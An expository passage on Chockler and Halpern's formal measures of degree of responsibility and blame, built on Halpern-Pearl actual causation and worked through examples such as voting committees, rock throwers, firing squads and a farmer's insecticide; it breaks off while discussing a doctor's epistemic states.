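# Formal measures of degree of responsibility and blame, and how well they match human judgment

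## What does it take to be a cause of a shared outcome?

A formal measure of degree of responsibility assigns a number, usually between 0 and 1, to how responsible a person's act was for an outcome. Such measures matter most when several people bring about the outcome together, as when a committee passes a policy or a team loses a match. Chockler and Halpern (2004) proposed an influential measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. They set the degree of responsibility at 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the person's act decides the outcome. They defined blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. Psychologists have since asked people to rate how responsible teammates and voters are, and have compared the ratings with the formula's results.

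Both numbers depend on what it means for an act to be a cause of an outcome. An act that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, however careless or wicked it was, though its degree of blame can still be above 0 if the person thought it possible that the act would be a cause. Philosophers call the causing of one event on one occasion "actual causation", and they have found it surprisingly hard to define. It differs from what a general claim like "Smoking causes cancer" describes, since someone can accept that claim while doubting that Joe's smoking caused Joe's cancer.

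### A committee of two

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum describe about the smallest case in which the difficulty appears. Jack and Bill sit on a committee that needs only one yes vote to pass a policy. Both vote yes, and the policy passes.

A causal model of this committee is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on the others. Let J be 1 if Jack votes yes and 0 if he votes no, let B be the same for Bill, and let P be 1 if the policy passes and 0 if it fails. The voting rule is P = max(J, B), the larger of the two values, so one yes vote is enough. A background variable determines J and B. It stands for whatever led each man to vote as he did, which the model leaves unexplained. A context is a particular setting of the background variable. In the context of the story, J = 1 and B = 1, so P = 1.

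Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign here to an assignment in a programming language. Unlike in algebra, the right-hand side determines the left and not the other way round. For example, if Jack had voted differently, the policy might have failed, but if a minister had struck the policy down by decree, Jack's vote would have stayed the same.

This one-way reading makes it possible to define an intervention, which sets a variable's value directly. To find out what would have happened if Jack had voted no, one replaces the equation that normally determines J with J = 0, leaves every other equation alone and works out the rest. This is written [J ← 0]. Bill's vote stays at 1, because nothing in the model makes Bill respond to Jack. If Bill always copied Jack, the model would contain the equation B = J, and the same intervention would change Bill's vote to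 0 as well. The models in this literature generally contain no loops, so each combination of context and intervention leads to exactly one result.

Halpern and Pearl explain causation with a model that already contains causal equations. They don't consider this circular, because they are not trying to reduce causation to something else. The equations represent general knowledge, such as how the committee counts votes, and the definition uses that knowledge to determine what caused a particular result. This seems right, but it means that every verdict is relative to a model, so two people who choose different variables can reach different verdicts about the same events.

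### The simple counterfactual test

The obvious test for whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. David Hume stated this test in 1748 ("if the first object had not been, the second never had existed"), the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on it in 1973, and lawyers call it the but-for test.

The test works well when Jack votes yes and Bill votes no. Setting J to 0 gives P = max(0, 0) = 0, so the policy passed because of Jack. But if both vote yes, setting J to 0 gives P = max(0, 1) = 1, and setting B to 0 instead gives P = max(1, 0) = 1. Neither change alters the outcome, so by this test nobody on the committee caused the policy to pass, even though everyone voted for it.

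An outcome is overdetermined when it would have occurred even if any one contributor had acted differently. This is common in voting. A candidate who wins 11–0 would still have won if any one supporter had voted the other way, so by the simple test of whether the outcome depended on each vote, none of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory.

Such cases also arise outside committees. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) begins with a real siege in London that ended when three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, each enough to kill him. Removing any one shot would not have saved him, but in the paper's model of the siege, nobody would have fired if he had not aimed the gun. The simple test therefore counts his aiming the gun as a cause of his death,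 but none of the three shots.

One way to rescue the test is to describe the outcome in more detail. Without the first marksman's shot, the barrister would not have died exactly as he did, and without Jack's yes, the policy would not have passed by two votes to none. Lagnado and his co-authors object that this changes what is being explained. The inquest was meant to explain why the barrister died, and small differences in how he died don't change the fact that he did.

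Another way is to say that the cause was the fact that Jack or Bill voted yes, rather than either vote alone. If neither had voted yes, the policy would have failed. Halpern and Pearl do not allow causes of this form. They argue that once all the facts are known, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did. One might dispute this argument, but the proposal has a more practical defect, which is that it does not tell us how responsible Jack is.

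According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought that symmetrical cases like these are poor tests of a theory because they elicit no clear judgements. That may be right about the word "cause", but it is much less plausible for responsibility, since we readily judge that Jack and Bill are each at least partly responsible.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

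Halpern and Pearl's remedy keeps the simple test but allows it to be applied in hypothetical situations. Jack's vote made no difference given that Bill also voted yes, but if Bill had voted no, the result would have depended entirely on Jack. A contingency is a hypothetical setting of other variables, such as Bill voting no, under which one asks whether an act makes a difference. An act is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Very roughly, an act is a cause if it is pivotal under some permitted contingency.

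Most of the difficulty is in deciding what one is permitted to suppose, because without limits far too many things become causes. The definition therefore has three conditions, called AC1, AC2 and AC3. There are several versions of the definition, and the one below is from Chockler and Halpern (2004). X = x stands for the act (which may involve several variables), φ for the outcome, M for the model and u for the context. The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in the model and context on its left, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur.

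AC1 requires that the act and the outcome both really happened.

AC2 requires that one can divide the variables of the model (leaving out the background) into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and find alternative values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that both of these hold:

(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ

(b) for every selection Z′ (possibly empty) of variables in Z other than X, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ

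Here z* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had.

AC3 requires that X contain nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it satisfies AC2 on its own.

In AC2, the group Z contains the act, the outcome and whatever lies on the path between them, while W contains the variables one may change. Part (a) is the simple counterfactual test, run under the contingency W = w′. Part (b) checks the effect of changing W. It requires that the outcome return when the act is restored to its actual value and the contingency is kept in place, even if any of the variables along the path are also reset to their actual values.

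Jack voted yes and the policy passed, so his vote satisfies AC1. For AC2, Z contains J and P, W contains B, and the contingency is that Bill votes no. Part (a) sets [J ← 0, B ← 0], which gives P = max(0, 0) = 0, so the policy fails as required. Part (b) restores Jack's yes while Bill stays at no, which gives P = max(1, 0) = 1. The only other variable in Z is P itself, and setting P to its actual value of 1 leaves it at 1. AC3 holds because a single vote has no smaller part that could satisfy AC1 and AC2. Jack's vote is therefore a cause of the policy's passing, and by the same steps so is Bill's.

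AC3 matters when someone proposes a larger cause. "Jack voted yes and sneezed" would get through the other two conditions, and AC3 throws it out because the vote suffices without the sneeze. It also throws out "Jack and Bill both voted yes", since each vote already qualifies alone. (On this last point Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later went the other way, making the pair of votes the cause and each vote only a part of it.)

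The definition does not count every voter as a cause. Suppose Bill had voted no and the policy had passed on Jack's vote. Bill's no would not be a cause of its passing, because part (a) requires some contingency under which switching Bill's vote to yes makes the policy fail. There is no such contingency under a rule where any yes is enough to pass the policy.

Part (b) makes no difference in the committee example, but it matters in another example that philosophers have discussed at length. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. A model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) doesn't give this result, because it has the same structure as Jack and Bill's committee, so both throws qualify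 as causes.

Chockler and Halpern's better model adds two variables, one for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and one for Billy's rock hitting it, with an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. One could try to show that Billy's throw was a cause by supposing that Suzy never threw. Part (a) is then satisfied, because the bottle survives if Billy doesn't throw either. Part (b) fails, because it requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws and Suzy does not, even if "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value of 0, and with that reset the bottle stays whole. No other division of the variables satisfies both parts, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

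The same thing could happen in a committee. If a clerk read the votes aloud and stopped counting at the first yes, one could argue for modelling Jack as Suzy and Bill as Billy. When everyone casts and counts the votes together, the three-variable model is the natural one.

The definition's inventors defend it by how well it handles examples and do not claim to have proved that it is the right one. Critics have found other examples in which it gives odd answers, and Lagnado and colleagues, who use the framework in their psychological research, grant that the dispute over which contingencies to permit is unresolved. Most of the problems arise in cases with more structure than a simple vote. In cases of plain overdetermination, the definition gives the answer people expect.

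### Tasks for all and tasks for any

Under Jack and Bill's rule, the committee has a disjunctive task, which succeeds if at least one member succeeds. So does a quiz team that scores when any member knows the answer. A conjunctive task succeeds only if every member succeeds. A human pyramid, for example, collapses if one acrobat slips. Changing the equation to P = min(J, B) makes the committee's task conjunctive, because the policy then needs both votes.

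| Rule | Votes | Result | Would one changed vote alter the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes is enough | both yes | passes | no |
| One yes is enough | both no | fails | yes, either one |
| Both must say yes | both yes | passes | yes, either one |
| Both must say yes | both no | fails | no |

The overdetermined cases are the win under the disjunctive rule and the loss under the conjunctive rule, and they have the same structure. When one yes is enough to pass a policy, a second yes is surplus, and the policy fails only if everyone votes no. When passing takes everyone's yes, one no is enough to defeat the policy, and a second no is surplus. Lagnado and colleagues make the general point that a rule which is disjunctive for a win is conjunctive for a loss, and vice versa.

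Most real committees require something between a single yes vote and unanimity. If a policy needs T yes votes out of n, it fails once n − T + 1 members vote no. In an eleven-member committee with a simple majority rule, it takes six votes to pass a policy and six to block it, so wins and losses are symmetric. The difference is greatest when T is 1 or 11, because one side then needs a single vote and the other needs all eleven. In those cases it matters a good deal whether one is assigning credit or blame.

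### Causing, answering for and being to blame

The responsibility discussed so far is causal, which is narrower than what people often mean by the word. Moral responsibility also depends on what kind of agent someone is and how they came to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a young child, who can cause an outcome without being the kind of agent people hold to account. Blame is a response to someone who is morally responsible for something bad. Ignorance can rule it out, as when someone causes an explosion by flipping a switch they had no reason to think was dangerous. The marksmen in the siege caused a death, but the inquest held that they had fired lawfully. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and available alternatives out of their definitions. They have no doubt that Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at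 Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done.

### Why a yes or no is not enough

Even for causal responsibility the definition is incomplete, because it makes being a cause all-or-nothing. Each of the six voters behind a 6–5 victory is a cause of it, and so is each of the eleven behind an 11–0 victory. Jack is a cause when he and Bill carry the policy 2–0, and he is no less a cause when eight more colleagues join them. Yet it is natural to think that a voter in the 6–5 election bears more responsibility for the result than a voter in the landslide, and this led Chockler and Halpern to want a measure with degrees. The definition already gave them a basis for one, the number of other people who must change sides before a given vote becomes pivotal, which is one for Jack in the 2–0 vote and five for any supporter in the 11–0 election.

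## How is a degree of responsibility calculated?

Chockler and Halpern add one to this number of changes and take the reciprocal, which gives Jack a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and each supporter in the 11–0 election a degree of 1/6.

The full definition builds on AC2, the condition that divides a model's variables into a group Z (the act, the outcome and whatever lies between them) and a group W, which one may set to new values w′. The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ, in model M and context u, is

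- 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ;
- 1/(k+1) if X = x is a cause of φ, where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values in w′ differ from their actual values, across all the choices of Z, W, x′ and w′ that satisfy AC2.

A variable in W that keeps its actual value adds nothing to k. The act itself is not in W, so the "+1" accounts for it. So k+1 can be read as the size of the smallest permitted set of changes, including the change to the act, that would have undone the outcome.

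The theory of causation does not require this particular fraction. Any other function that falls as k rises, such as 1/2ᵏ, would rank people in the same order, but it would change averages of the degrees, such as the degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern defend both the fraction and the definition of cause it relies on by how well they capture our intuitions.

### Votes

The 11–0 election can be modelled with one variable for each voter and one for the outcome. If four other supporters switch, the count is 7–4, and the candidate still wins 6–5 if our voter switches too. If five others switch, the count is 6–5 and each remaining supporter is pivotal, so k = 5. Part (b) of AC2 also holds, because the candidate still wins when those five switch and our voter does not. In a 1001–0 election, it takes 501 votes to win, so 500 others must switch and each supporter's degree is 1/501. In a 6–5 election,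 k = 0 and each of the six supporters has degree 1. The five people who voted for the loser have degree 0 because they did not cause the victory.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose a policy gets v yes votes and needs T votes, its threshold, to pass.

If the policy passes, v is at least T. A yes vote is pivotal when exactly T people, including that voter, vote yes. Lowering the total from v to T requires changing v − T of the other yes votes to no, and fewer changes would not be enough because each lowers the total by only one. So k = v − T, and each yes voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(v − T + 1).

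If the policy fails, v is less than T. A no vote is pivotal when exactly T − 1 of the other members vote yes. Since v of them already do, another T − 1 − v must change from no to yes. Adding one gives T − v, so each no voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(T − v).

For a committee of five, the rule gives these degrees to each member who voted the way the result went:

| Yes votes | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
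|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails, 1 | fails, 1/3 | fails, 1/5 |
| 1 | passes, 1 | fails, 1/2 | fails, 1/4 |
| 2 | passes, 1/2 | fails, 1 | fails, 1/3 |
| 3 | passes, 1/3 | passes, 1 | fails, 1/2 |
| 4 | passes, 1/4 | passes, 1/2 | fails, 1 |
| 5 | passes, 1/5 | passes, 1/3 | passes, 1 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the distance from the threshold. Neither formula includes the size of the committee, so someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has the same degree of responsibility, 1, as each person who voted for the winner in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about this, because a voter in the larger election could fairly object that many other people also voted for the winner. They mention the Shapley value, a tool from game theory, as a possible way to distinguish the two elections.

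Engineers may find the insensitivity to size less troubling. Chockler and Halpern also apply the measure to checking computer programs. A specification might require that some condition hold at least once during a run. If the condition holds in three states of the program, each state has degree 1/3, as in a three-vote win with T = 1. The low degree reflects robustness, since the program would still meet the specification if the condition failed in any two of those states. It can also be a sign that the specification is incomplete, if the condition needed to hold three times.

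### Why the degrees don't add up to 1

People's degrees of responsibility for an outcome need not add up to 1, even though the term suggests shares of a whole. In the 6–5 election, six people each have degree 1, for a total of 6. The total is 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 1001/501, just under 2, in the 1001–0 election.

When a policy passes, the yes voters' degrees add up to v/(v − T + 1), which equals 1 only when T = 1. When a policy fails, the no voters' degrees add up to 1 only if passing required everyone's vote. In those two cases, any one person on the winning side was enough to secure the result, and the measure happens to divide responsibility equally among them. Otherwise the total is above 1, because the same change of vote by one member can count in the calculation for many others.

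This is not obviously a defect. Two people who must both turn a key to launch a missile are each fully responsible for the launch, and the other person's involvement doesn't halve that responsibility. But it rules out using the numbers directly to divide costs.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at Ned's $100 bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If one rock is enough to break the bottle, each thrower has degree 1/2, and charging them $50 each seems natural. If it takes two rocks, each has degree 1, though presumably Ned should not collect $200. American tort law often ignores such differences. Under one standard principle, a wrongdoer's responsibility is not reduced because somebody else also caused the injury, and if Billy is broke, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

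### Suzy and Billy

In the original story, where Suzy's rock arrives first, her degree of responsibility depends on how one models the throws.

In the simple three-variable model, only one change is needed to make Suzy's throw pivotal: Billy does not throw. Her degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, and by symmetry so is Billy's.

In the finer model, which has separate variables for the hits, one can put "Billy throws" and "Billy's rock hits" into W and leave both at their actual values, 1 and 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, her rock doesn't hit, Billy's rock still doesn't hit because its variable is held at 0, and the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is pivotal without any changes, so k = 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. Billy's is 0 because his throw is not a cause.

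This calculation relies on a strange situation in which Suzy holds back and Billy throws but misses, even though he is a perfect shot in the story. Chockler and Halpern therefore consider a version of the definition that excludes unreasonable contingencies. Under this version, Suzy is pivotal only if Billy does not throw. That requires one change, so her degree of responsibility returns to 1/2.

| Treatment | Suzy | Billy |
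|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Finer model | 1 | 0 |
| Finer model, unreasonable contingencies barred | 1/2 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern think the last row captures a significant intuition, since a thrower with a backup seems less responsible than one without. It is somewhat awkward, though, that the restriction rules out Billy's impossible miss when it would raise Suzy's degree of responsibility but allows it in the argument that Billy is not a cause. That argument also uses a situation in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and he misses. The restriction allows this because it applies to the contingency and the act, not to the resetting of variables in part (b).

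Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards dependence on the model as a feature. People who disagree about a cause can argue about which model better represents the world, and he points out that they often do so in court. This is a good defence of using five variables instead of three, since the three-variable model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. It is a weaker defence of the choice between degrees of 1 and 1/2 in the five-variable model, since two people could agree on every variable and equation and still disagree about whether a perfect shot may miss.

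### What counts as one change?

The degree of responsibility depends on how the model divides events into variables, because the measure counts how many variables must change. Chockler and Halpern give the example of an 11–0 election in which one variable represents the first voter and a single variable, Y, records how the other ten voted. Changing Y from ten votes in favour to five in favour and five against counts as one change, so the first voter's degree is 1/2, up from 1/6 when each voter has a separate variable.

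The degree also depends on which values a variable can take. Suppose the ten other voters had to vote as a bloc, so that Y could only be all in favour or all against. The bloc would win either way, so the first voter could never be pivotal and their degree would be 0, even though the ballots are the same in all three models.

Halpern discusses a stranger case, due to the philosopher Jonathan Livengood. Candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2. With only two candidates, B's supporters are not causes of A's victory. Now add a third candidate, C, for whom nobody votes. If eight of A's supporters had switched to C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by switching to C, so each of B's supporters now counts as a cause of A's victory. Eight changes are needed to make such a vote pivotal, so the supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/9. A vote for A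 becomes pivotal after seven changes, which gives each of A's supporters a degree of 1/8. It is hard to believe that voting against the winner makes someone almost as responsible for the victory as voting for him.

When variables are quantities, a change of any size counts as one change. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill them, A is pivotal and has degree 1. B's degree depends on what A could have done instead. If A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, B could never have made a difference and has degree 0. If A could also have dumped 50 kilograms, B would have been pivotal in that case and has degree 1/2. B's degree would be the same if that amount were 75 or 25 kilograms.

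Chockler and Halpern suggest addressing some of these problems by weighting the variables. The degree of responsibility becomes wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where wt(X) is the weight of the act's variable and wt(W) is the smallest total weight of other variables that satisfies AC2. If every weight is 1, this is meant to reduce to the original measure. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put both people's unweighted degree at 1/2 and suggest that the first should have more. The figure of 1/2 seems to be a slip. The porch would have stood if either load had been missing, so each person is pivotal and has degree 1, and weights cannot change that because W is empty. The example works if the porch can bear only 50 pounds. Either load alone would then collapse it, so the unweighted degrees are both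 1/2, and weighting by pounds gives 0.9 and 0.1.

They also say that suitable weights would correct the result for the election with the merged variable Y. That is true, but the obvious weight for ten voters is 10, which gives the first voter a degree of responsibility of 1/11. Getting 1/6 requires a weight of 5, and the only apparent reason to choose 5 is that it reproduces the answer already calculated with separate voters.

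### Later versions of the definition

All the numbers so far use the definition of cause from the previous section, which Halpern and Pearl revised in 2005 because of a case like this. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. Intuitively, A's act had nothing to do with the death. But the older definition counts it as a cause, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. Those are two changes from what happened, so the act's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

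The revision strengthens part (b) of AC2. The outcome must now occur under any subset of the contingency's changes, not just all of them together, with the remaining variables left as they were. If C is stopped from shooting but B is left as he was, the gun is loaded but nobody shoots, and the prisoner lives. A's act therefore fails the test, and its degree of responsibility falls to 0.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) applies the formula 1/(k+1) unchanged to the revised definition. Because the new condition only removes contingencies, the degree of a single act can fall but never rise. In a simple vote it stays the same. If five supporters switch in the 11–0 election and some of them then switch back, the candidate only wins by more, so each supporter's degree is still 1/6. In models more complicated than a vote,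 finding k can be very hard. For single acts under the revised definition, Aleksandrowicz and colleagues proved the task complete for the class FP^(Σ₂ᴾ[log n]), which means roughly that it takes a logarithmic number of calls to a solver for problems believed to be harder than NP.

Halpern's 2015 modification makes a larger change, allowing other variables to be frozen only at the values they actually had. We can still freeze "Billy's rock hits" at 0, but we can't suppose that Billy never threw. In the 11–0 election, no single vote is then a cause, because the other ten votes give the candidate a majority whatever the eleventh voter does. The causes are sets of six votes, because changing any six makes the candidate lose 6–5, while changing only five does not.

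The old formula fails here if it is applied literally. No variable in W ever changes, so k is always 0, and every set of six votes gets degree 1 while an individual voter gets 0. The solution is to count the variables in the cause as well. Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* covers the measure under the heading "A Naive Definition of Responsibility". *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) credits the book with extending the measure to the later definitions of cause, and gives a form that works with any of them. Let s be the number of variables in the cause plus the number in the contingency, and let m be the number of variables in the cause that are the person's own acts. The degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/s over all the causes in which the person takes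 part.

In the 11–0 election, the cause contains six votes, the contingency is empty and each voter contributes one vote, so the degree is again 1/6. In the 6–5 election, a single vote is a cause, so the degree is 1. The general threshold rule also still holds, since the smallest set of yes votes whose reversal defeats a policy has v − T + 1 members.

The versions give different degrees of responsibility outside simple votes. The 2015 column below uses m/s and allows freezing any variable, although Triantafyllou and colleagues allow freezing only actions.

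| Act | Original | 2005 revision | 2015 modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote in an 11–0 win | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Loading the gun that B never fires | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suzy's throw, finer model | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A vote for B in the 17–2–0 election | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Company B's 60 kg, if A could have dumped 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The modification handles these cases well. Suzy gets 1/2 without any special rule about unreasonable contingencies, because the frozen variable counts towards s. The supporters of the losing candidate correctly get 0. The result for Company B is more debatable, since Halpern notes that the law would typically treat it as a contributing cause, but B's degree of responsibility no longer depends on what A might have dumped.

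The choice of variables still matters. *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, cautions that judgements in law and everyday life can vary with how one describes the events. In the election with ten merged voters, for example, changing Y alone is enough to reverse the result, so Y is a cause by itself, and AC3 excludes any larger cause that adds the first voter. That voter is no longer part of any cause, so their degree of responsibility under the 2015 modification drops from 1/6 to 0, whereas under the original definition it rose to 1/2.

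## How does the degree of blame allow for what the agent believed?

When one yes vote is enough and Jack and Bill both vote yes, Jack's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether or not he knew how Bill would vote, because degree of responsibility depends only on what happened and how the world works. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what the agent believed, or should have believed, about these things.

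### Averaging over situations

Chockler and Halpern call a causal model together with a context a situation. An epistemic state consists of a set K of situations that the agent considers possible before acting, and a probability Pr for each. Relative to that epistemic state, the degree of blame of setting X to x for the outcome φ is

Σ dr((M[X ← x], u), X = x, φ) · Pr((M, u)),

where the sum runs over all the situations (M, u) in K, dr is the degree of responsibility, and M[X ← x] is the model M with the act performed. So for each situation, one supposes that the agent acts, works out the resulting degree of responsibility and multiplies it by the probability of that situation. The degree of blame is the total. If the agent is certain of the true situation, there is only one term, and blame equals responsibility.

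Suppose the policy is bad and Jack thinks there is a probability q that Bill will vote yes. If one yes vote is enough, Jack's yes vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if Bill also votes yes and 1 if he doesn't, so Jack's degree of blame is q/2 + (1 − q), or 1 − q/2. If the policy needs both votes, his degree of responsibility is 1 if Bill votes yes and 0 if Bill votes no, since the policy then fails, so his degree of blame is q. Greater confidence that Bill will vote yes therefore lowers Jack's blame when one yes vote is enough and raises it when both are needed. If he thinks Bill is equally likely to vote either way, his degree of blame is 3/4 under the first rule and 1/2 under the second.

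The formal definition of degree of blame supposes that the agent performs the act in every situation, which is easy to overlook. Shortly before stating it, Halpern gives an example in which someone considers three situations equally likely. In the first, lightning starts a forest fire and the arsonist drops no match. In the second, there is both lightning and a match, and either would have been enough. In the third, there are both, and the fire needed both. The match's degrees of responsibility are 0, 1/2 and 1, and Halpern gives their average, 1/2, as the degree of blame. But under the formal definition, the arsonist drops the match in the first situation too. The match then joins the lightning there and has degree 1/2, so the average rises to 2/3. The figure of 1/2 suits an onlooker who doesn't know whether the arsonist dropped a match, while 2/3 suits an arsonist deciding whether to drop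 one.

The example also contains both kinds of uncertainty that Chockler and Halpern distinguish. An agent may be unsure of the context, which covers facts such as whether lightning has struck or a patient has high blood pressure. An agent may also be unsure of the equations, which describe how the world works, such as whether a fire needs two sources or a drug has side effects. Halpern points out that one can always express doubt about the equations as doubt about the context by adding a background variable that determines which equation applies. Using two models is sometimes simpler, such as one in which smoking causes cancer and one in which it doesn't.

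### The firing squad

Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each marksman considers ten situations possible, one for each rifle that might hold the bullet, and his shot causes the death in only one of them. If he thinks they are equally likely, his degree of blame is 1/10.

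A marksman who thinks he has the live bullet with probability p has a degree of blame of p, no matter how inaccurate that belief is. If he has the bullet but is certain that he has a blank, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0. These values are swapped if he has a blank but is certain that he has the bullet.

People are often responsible for outcomes they are not to blame for. Chockler and Halpern discuss a child who pokes at the trigger of a gun out of curiosity and kills his father. The father would have lived if the child had left the gun alone, so the child's degree of responsibility is 1, but his degree of blame may well be 0 because he had no idea this could happen.

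They make a similar point about a case from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Someone throws a lit cigarette into the bracken near a forest, and just as the resulting fire is about to go out, another person deliberately pours oil on it. The forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the person with the oil caused this. In Chockler and Halpern's framework, the smoker is also a cause if the other person would not have started a fire otherwise, but the smoker's degree of blame may be quite low. This seems a sensible way to treat the case, since few smokers expect a stranger to come along with oil. (They put the smoker's degree of responsibility at 1/2. It should apparently be 1, since on this description the forest would have survived if the smoker had not thrown the cigarette.)

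Averaging can also assign the same degree of blame in situations that seem quite different. Suppose that in a second squad all ten rifles hold live bullets, everyone knows it, and all ten bullets hit the prisoner at once, each with enough force to kill him. Nine other shots must change before any one is pivotal, so each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. His degree of blame is also 1/10, the same as for a marksman in the original squad. Yet knowing that you are one of ten killers seems quite different from having a one in ten chance of being the only killer. The degrees of blame are equal only because responsibility is defined as 1/(k+1). If it were defined as 1/2ᵏ, blame would be 1/512 in the second squad and still 1/10 in the original. The choice of function can therefore change how people rank in degree of blame.

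### What Suzy expected of Billy

In Chockler and Halpern's next example, the degree of responsibility is sometimes a fraction. Suzy is about to throw a rock at the bottle, and is unsure what Billy will do. If he throws normally, her rock will hit first, but if he throws extra hard, both rocks will hit together. He may also have thrown already. She considers four situations equally likely:

| Situation | Suzy's responsibility | With unreasonable contingencies barred |
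|---|---|---|
| Billy has already broken the bottle | 0 | 0 |
| Billy throws extra hard and both rocks hit together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Billy throws normally and Suzy's rock hits first | 1 | 1/2 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 1 |
| Average (degree of blame) | 5/8 | 1/2 |

The columns differ only where Suzy's rock hits first. As before, her degree of responsibility in that case depends on whether one may suppose that Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses.

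Chockler and Halpern say in their introduction that they ignore situations in which the outcome had already occurred. In the example, however, the situation in which the bottle is already broken keeps its quarter of the probability and contributes 0 to the total. Leaving it out and dividing its probability equally among the other three situations would raise Suzy's degree of blame to 5/6, or to 2/3 with unreasonable contingencies barred. The calculation in the table makes sense if she throws without looking. If she can see that the bottle is whole, she doesn't consider it possible that it's already broken, and the higher figures are right.

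Once Suzy has seen exactly what happened, she considers only one situation possible, so her degree of blame equals her degree of responsibility. Halpern suggests using her earlier probabilities if she is deciding whether to throw, and her later ones if she is asking how much she is to blame for what happened.

### The farmer and the cold

Whether we use earlier or later probabilities can change how much someone should pay for a harm. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the statistician Glenn Shafer, a farmer called Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300 in discomfort and lost work. The neighbour catches a cold, and the question is how much Joe should pay.

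Chockler and Halpern's model divides people into three groups. About 70% won't catch a cold whether or not Joe sprays, 20% will catch one either way, and 10% will catch one only if he sprays. Nobody knows which group the neighbour belongs to. Joe's spraying has a degree of responsibility of 1 for a cold in the 10% group and 0 in the others, so before anyone falls ill his degree of blame is 1/10. His spraying raises the neighbour's expected loss by $30, from $60 to $90.

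The cold itself is evidence. It rules out the 70% group, and of the two groups left, the one that would have caught a cold anyway is twice as large. The probability that Joe's spraying was a cause is therefore 1/3, and so is his degree of blame, which suggests damages of $100. (Chockler and Halpern's wording swaps the two groups, so that the spraying causes the colds that people would have caught anyway, but their arithmetic is right.)

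The figures of $30 and $100 are consistent because about 30% of the neighbours catch colds. Paying $100 for each cold therefore costs Joe an average of $30 per neighbour, which equals the harm the spraying does, and nobody has to find out which colds he caused. But this works only because his degree of responsibility is always 1 or 0. If the extra colds occurred only when two farmers both sprayed, each farmer would be pivotal and have a degree of blame of 1/3. Together they would pay $200 per cold, twice the harm they had done.

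The probabilities in this calculation come from population statistics and from the fact that the neighbour fell ill, not from anything Joe believed. Halpern says the definition makes sense whether the probabilities are objective or represent the agent's beliefs. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes them more narrowly, as capturing an agent's epistemic state and not the actual probabilities of the variables' values. The formula is the same in both cases, but the results mean different things. Joe's 1/3 is the chance that he caused the cold. If he had no way of knowing that insecticide affects colds, we might make him pay, but it would be odd to blame him.

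### Which beliefs should count?

A doctor gives a patient a drug, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about this side effect. Her degree of responsibility for the death is 1. Chockler and Halpern consider three epistemic states that could be used to calculate her degree of blame.

Relative to what she actually believed before acting, it is 0, because in every situation she considered possible the drug was harmless.

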